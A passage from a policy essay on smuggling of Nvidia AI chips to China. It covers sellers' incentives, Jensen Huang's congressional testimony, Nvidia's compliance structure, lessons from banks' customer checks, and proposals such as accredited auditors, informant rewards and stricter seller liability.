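Nvidia is in a different position because it earns a much higher margin. If it supplied $200 million of chips for the order and kept 70 per cent, it would give up $140 million by refusing, while its maximum fine would be $400 million. The fine alone would make refusal worthwhile only if Nvidia expected at least a 35 per cent chance of being penalised. That seems far above its actual risk. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations but does not view the company as a target, according to a person quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

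But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell a refused buyer's allocation to somebody else and lose almost nothing. That may make sellers too willing to refuse. In the last row of the table, the builder would gain by refusing any buyer with more than a 5 per cent chance of diverting. At that threshold, it would turn away 19 honest buyers for every smuggler it stopped.

Diversion allegations could also make borrowing more expensive for Nvidia, even if no court ever finds the company liable. Nvidia faces a possible one-notch downgrade from the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings, which cited the allegations along with stricter export controls and the lack of a clear successor to Huang.

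### The people who do the checking

The inequality describes a company, but individual employees decide whether to ship. A salesperson on a commission of 0.1 per cent, for example, would lose $280,000 by refusing the Johor order, while the employer would pay any civil penalty, probably years later. The salesperson risks prison only by acting wilfully, so ignoring a vague suspicion is safer than investigating it.

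Compliance officers have the opposite incentive, because they get no bonus for approving an honest start-up but will be blamed for approving a customer whose servers turn up in Shanghai. A company will therefore tend to approve too many sales if its sales office does the checking, and may refuse too many if its compliance department decides alone.

Even an on-site inspection by the chip designer may not prevent diversion, because an inspector who comes to check the installation may never ask who owns the machines. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order of 2,400 chips that a broker arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed.

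Sellers could change these incentives cheaply by paying commission on large foreign orders only after an independent inspector had seen the servers running, say six months after delivery. The salesperson would then lose the commission if the machines disappeared.

The conflict of interest extends to how the rules are written. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House members that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and they supplied edits. Teter then joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. Officials often consult industry on whether a condition is workable, but here Nvidia represented buyers it was supposed to check,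 and those buyers were editing conditions meant to screen them.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

On 17 May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In support, he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to a news report published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Weight is a fair argument for the largest systems, but most of the known diversion cases involve ordinary eight-chip servers or loose chips.

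Huang repeated the claim to Bloomberg on 20 November 2025, the same day the Justice Department announced the arrests in the Florida smuggling case. Both dates come from Warren's letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee. By December Nvidia was saying that it did not see "widespread" smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. In March 2026 Warren and Banks asked whether Huang's earlier remarks had misled the officials then deciding on Nvidia's licences for China.

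Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that the supply chain had "too many points of leakages", according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*).

Warren asked Huang whether diversion had been going on when he denied it. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* quotes him as adding, "I made statements that were truthful." His answer covered only Megaspeed, but his 2025 statements were about all of Nvidia's customers. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he told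 another senator he first suspected diversion "around 2025". If he meant before November 2025, he was publicly denying diversion that he already suspected.

Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed should have made it more cautious. Epoch AI quotes a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have been in transit or in storage. But they made up more than a third of Megaspeed's chips, and Nvidia had good reason to say it did not know where they were.

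### Nvidia's defence and the senators' case

Nvidia's defence is partly that it cannot see far enough down the supply chain. Huang told senators that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reports. This is often true, but it is a less convincing defence in the case of Megaspeed, which Nvidia had appointed as a cloud partner and whose buildings its staff had visited.

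Huang also maintains that Nvidia has followed the law. In his written statement, which CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee tomorrow* prints in full, he said he thought the company had never supplied restricted hardware to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Under the EAR, however, "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability, and his statement would be true even of a company that had wilfully avoided forming a belief.

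Nvidia also cites new measures in its defence. It has created compliance and intelligence posts and now requires tracking software for foreign rental companies. Huang added that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Senators of both parties argued that Nvidia had not wanted to know about diversion. Kennedy asked whether an affair with an executive at a company buying billions of dollars of chips had raised any red flags, and Huang said it had not. In her opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Warren accused Huang of deliberately lying in order to sell to front companies. She also said he had lobbied against chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill. Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

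The public record better supports the charge that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was careless than the charge that he was deliberately deceptive. No published document shows that he knew of a particular diversion when he denied there was any. But the record shows that he made sweeping assurances about a subject he had not studied closely. Huang said he learned that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed only after he gave those assurances, and learned the reason only in the week of the hearing.

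Six months earlier, on 1 June 2026, Warren had written to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chaired the board's audit committee, to find out what those assurances were based on. She asked whether the committee considered diversion a material risk, whether it had reviewed customer checks and monitoring after the Supermicro indictment, and whether any outside auditor had examined Nvidia's compliance programme. She also asked which records the committee had received in support of the "no evidence" claims. That last question is the most useful, because the answer would show whether Nvidia had looked for diversion and found none or had hardly looked.

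### Who is in charge of compliance

When House members asked who ran Nvidia's export compliance, Huang named Teter, who denied it. Representative Gregory Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", according to Cyprus Mail. Representative Brian Mast said its controls seemed fit for a maker of video game chips.

Nvidia changed its new reporting lines for compliance twice in two weeks. On 17 November its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the existing trade compliance team was to report to the committee and the interim chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls*. When Huang returned on 23 November, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to a different board committee. A week later it said the officer would report to Huang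 and the full board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

Compliance officers commonly report to both. The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* says that Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. Nvidia has not said who can.

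### What banks' checks have achieved

Banks have policed their customers for far longer than chip sellers have. US law requires banks to identify customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. They are not allowed to tell the customer about a report, and the law protects them from being sued for making one. Chip sellers generally have no such duty to report and no equivalent protection.

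The work is expensive and produces many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. In one year they had spent about $2.4 billion, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports. The group wanted lighter rules, and a report can be useful even if no investigator calls the bank about it. Still, banks have good reason to report defensively, because regulators punish them more for failing to file a report than for filing a pointless one.

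It is also unclear how much crime bank checks prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize well under 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure does not count criminals whom the checks deterred or forced into slower and costlier methods. After decades of bank checks, researchers still don't know how much crime there would be without them, just as they don't know how many chips would be diverted without sellers' checks.

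The refusal of lawful customers is easier to document. In a GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border, about 80 per cent said they had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers attracted closer regulatory attention. Many of these customers were presumably lawful businesses that handled a lot of cash. Chip sellers could easily come to treat new compute rental companies in Malaysia the same way.

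Bank staff can be bribed, too. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. One network had moved more than $470 million through the bank with help from employees, whom it gave about $57,000 in gift cards.

Chip sellers have some advantages over banks. They handle far fewer transactions, and each is large enough to pay for a proper investigation. A server is also harder to move than money. But a bank sees its customers' transactions every day, while a server builder may hear nothing after delivery. If Congress requires chipmakers to report suspected diversion, as the Chip Security Act would, BIS should say what a useful report contains, or it may receive thousands of defensive reports that it has no staff to read.

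### Ways to strengthen the checks

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Grunewald, proposes that private auditors do part of the work. As Avellar and Grunewald describe it, BIS would accredit independent firms, which could inspect data centres, review sellers' customer checks and examine whom rental companies supply. The number of auditors could grow with the trade without a matching increase in BIS's staff.

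Auditors may favour whoever pays them, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce that risk. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to repeat tests. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. BIS could copy this by charging exporters a fee, assigning the auditors itself and reinspecting a few sites. Under such a system, the defendants in the Supermicro case, who allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, would at least have been unable to choose one.

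A larger BIS would raise the chance of discovery. On the assumptions in the table, doubling that chance would only make shipping cost the builder as much as refusing, so extra agents would work best alongside heavier consequences. But BIS can compare several sellers' records and impose penalties, which no auditor can do, and auditors' reports would be of little use if BIS had nobody to act on them.

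Rewards for informants could raise the chances of discovery and of proving what the seller knew, because an informant may have been present when the sale was discussed. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report export-control violations 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. If BIS fined the Johor seller $168 million, which is 30 per cent of the maximum fine, an employee who reported the seller could receive at least $16.8 million, or 60 times the salesperson's commission in the example. The scheme would do less against shell companies, which may have no employees outside the conspiracy and no money to pay a fine.

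Stricter liability would go further by making a seller pay whenever its servers reached China, whatever it knew. The seller would no longer benefit from avoiding information. In the example, *k* would rise to 100 per cent and the expected cost of shipping to $70 million, above the $28 million profit. The builder would then refuse any buyer with more than a 20 per cent chance of diverting. If it could easily sell the servers to someone else, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent, which most new companies in Southeast Asia would probably exceed.

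A more limited version would avoid much of that harm. Congress could make sellers liable for diversion by default but excuse those that had used a BIS-assigned auditor, checked the installation site and reported any missing servers promptly. An honest start-up could then pay for an audit and become safe to supply. A seller that skipped the checks would be liable for any diversion, even if it had suspected nothing.
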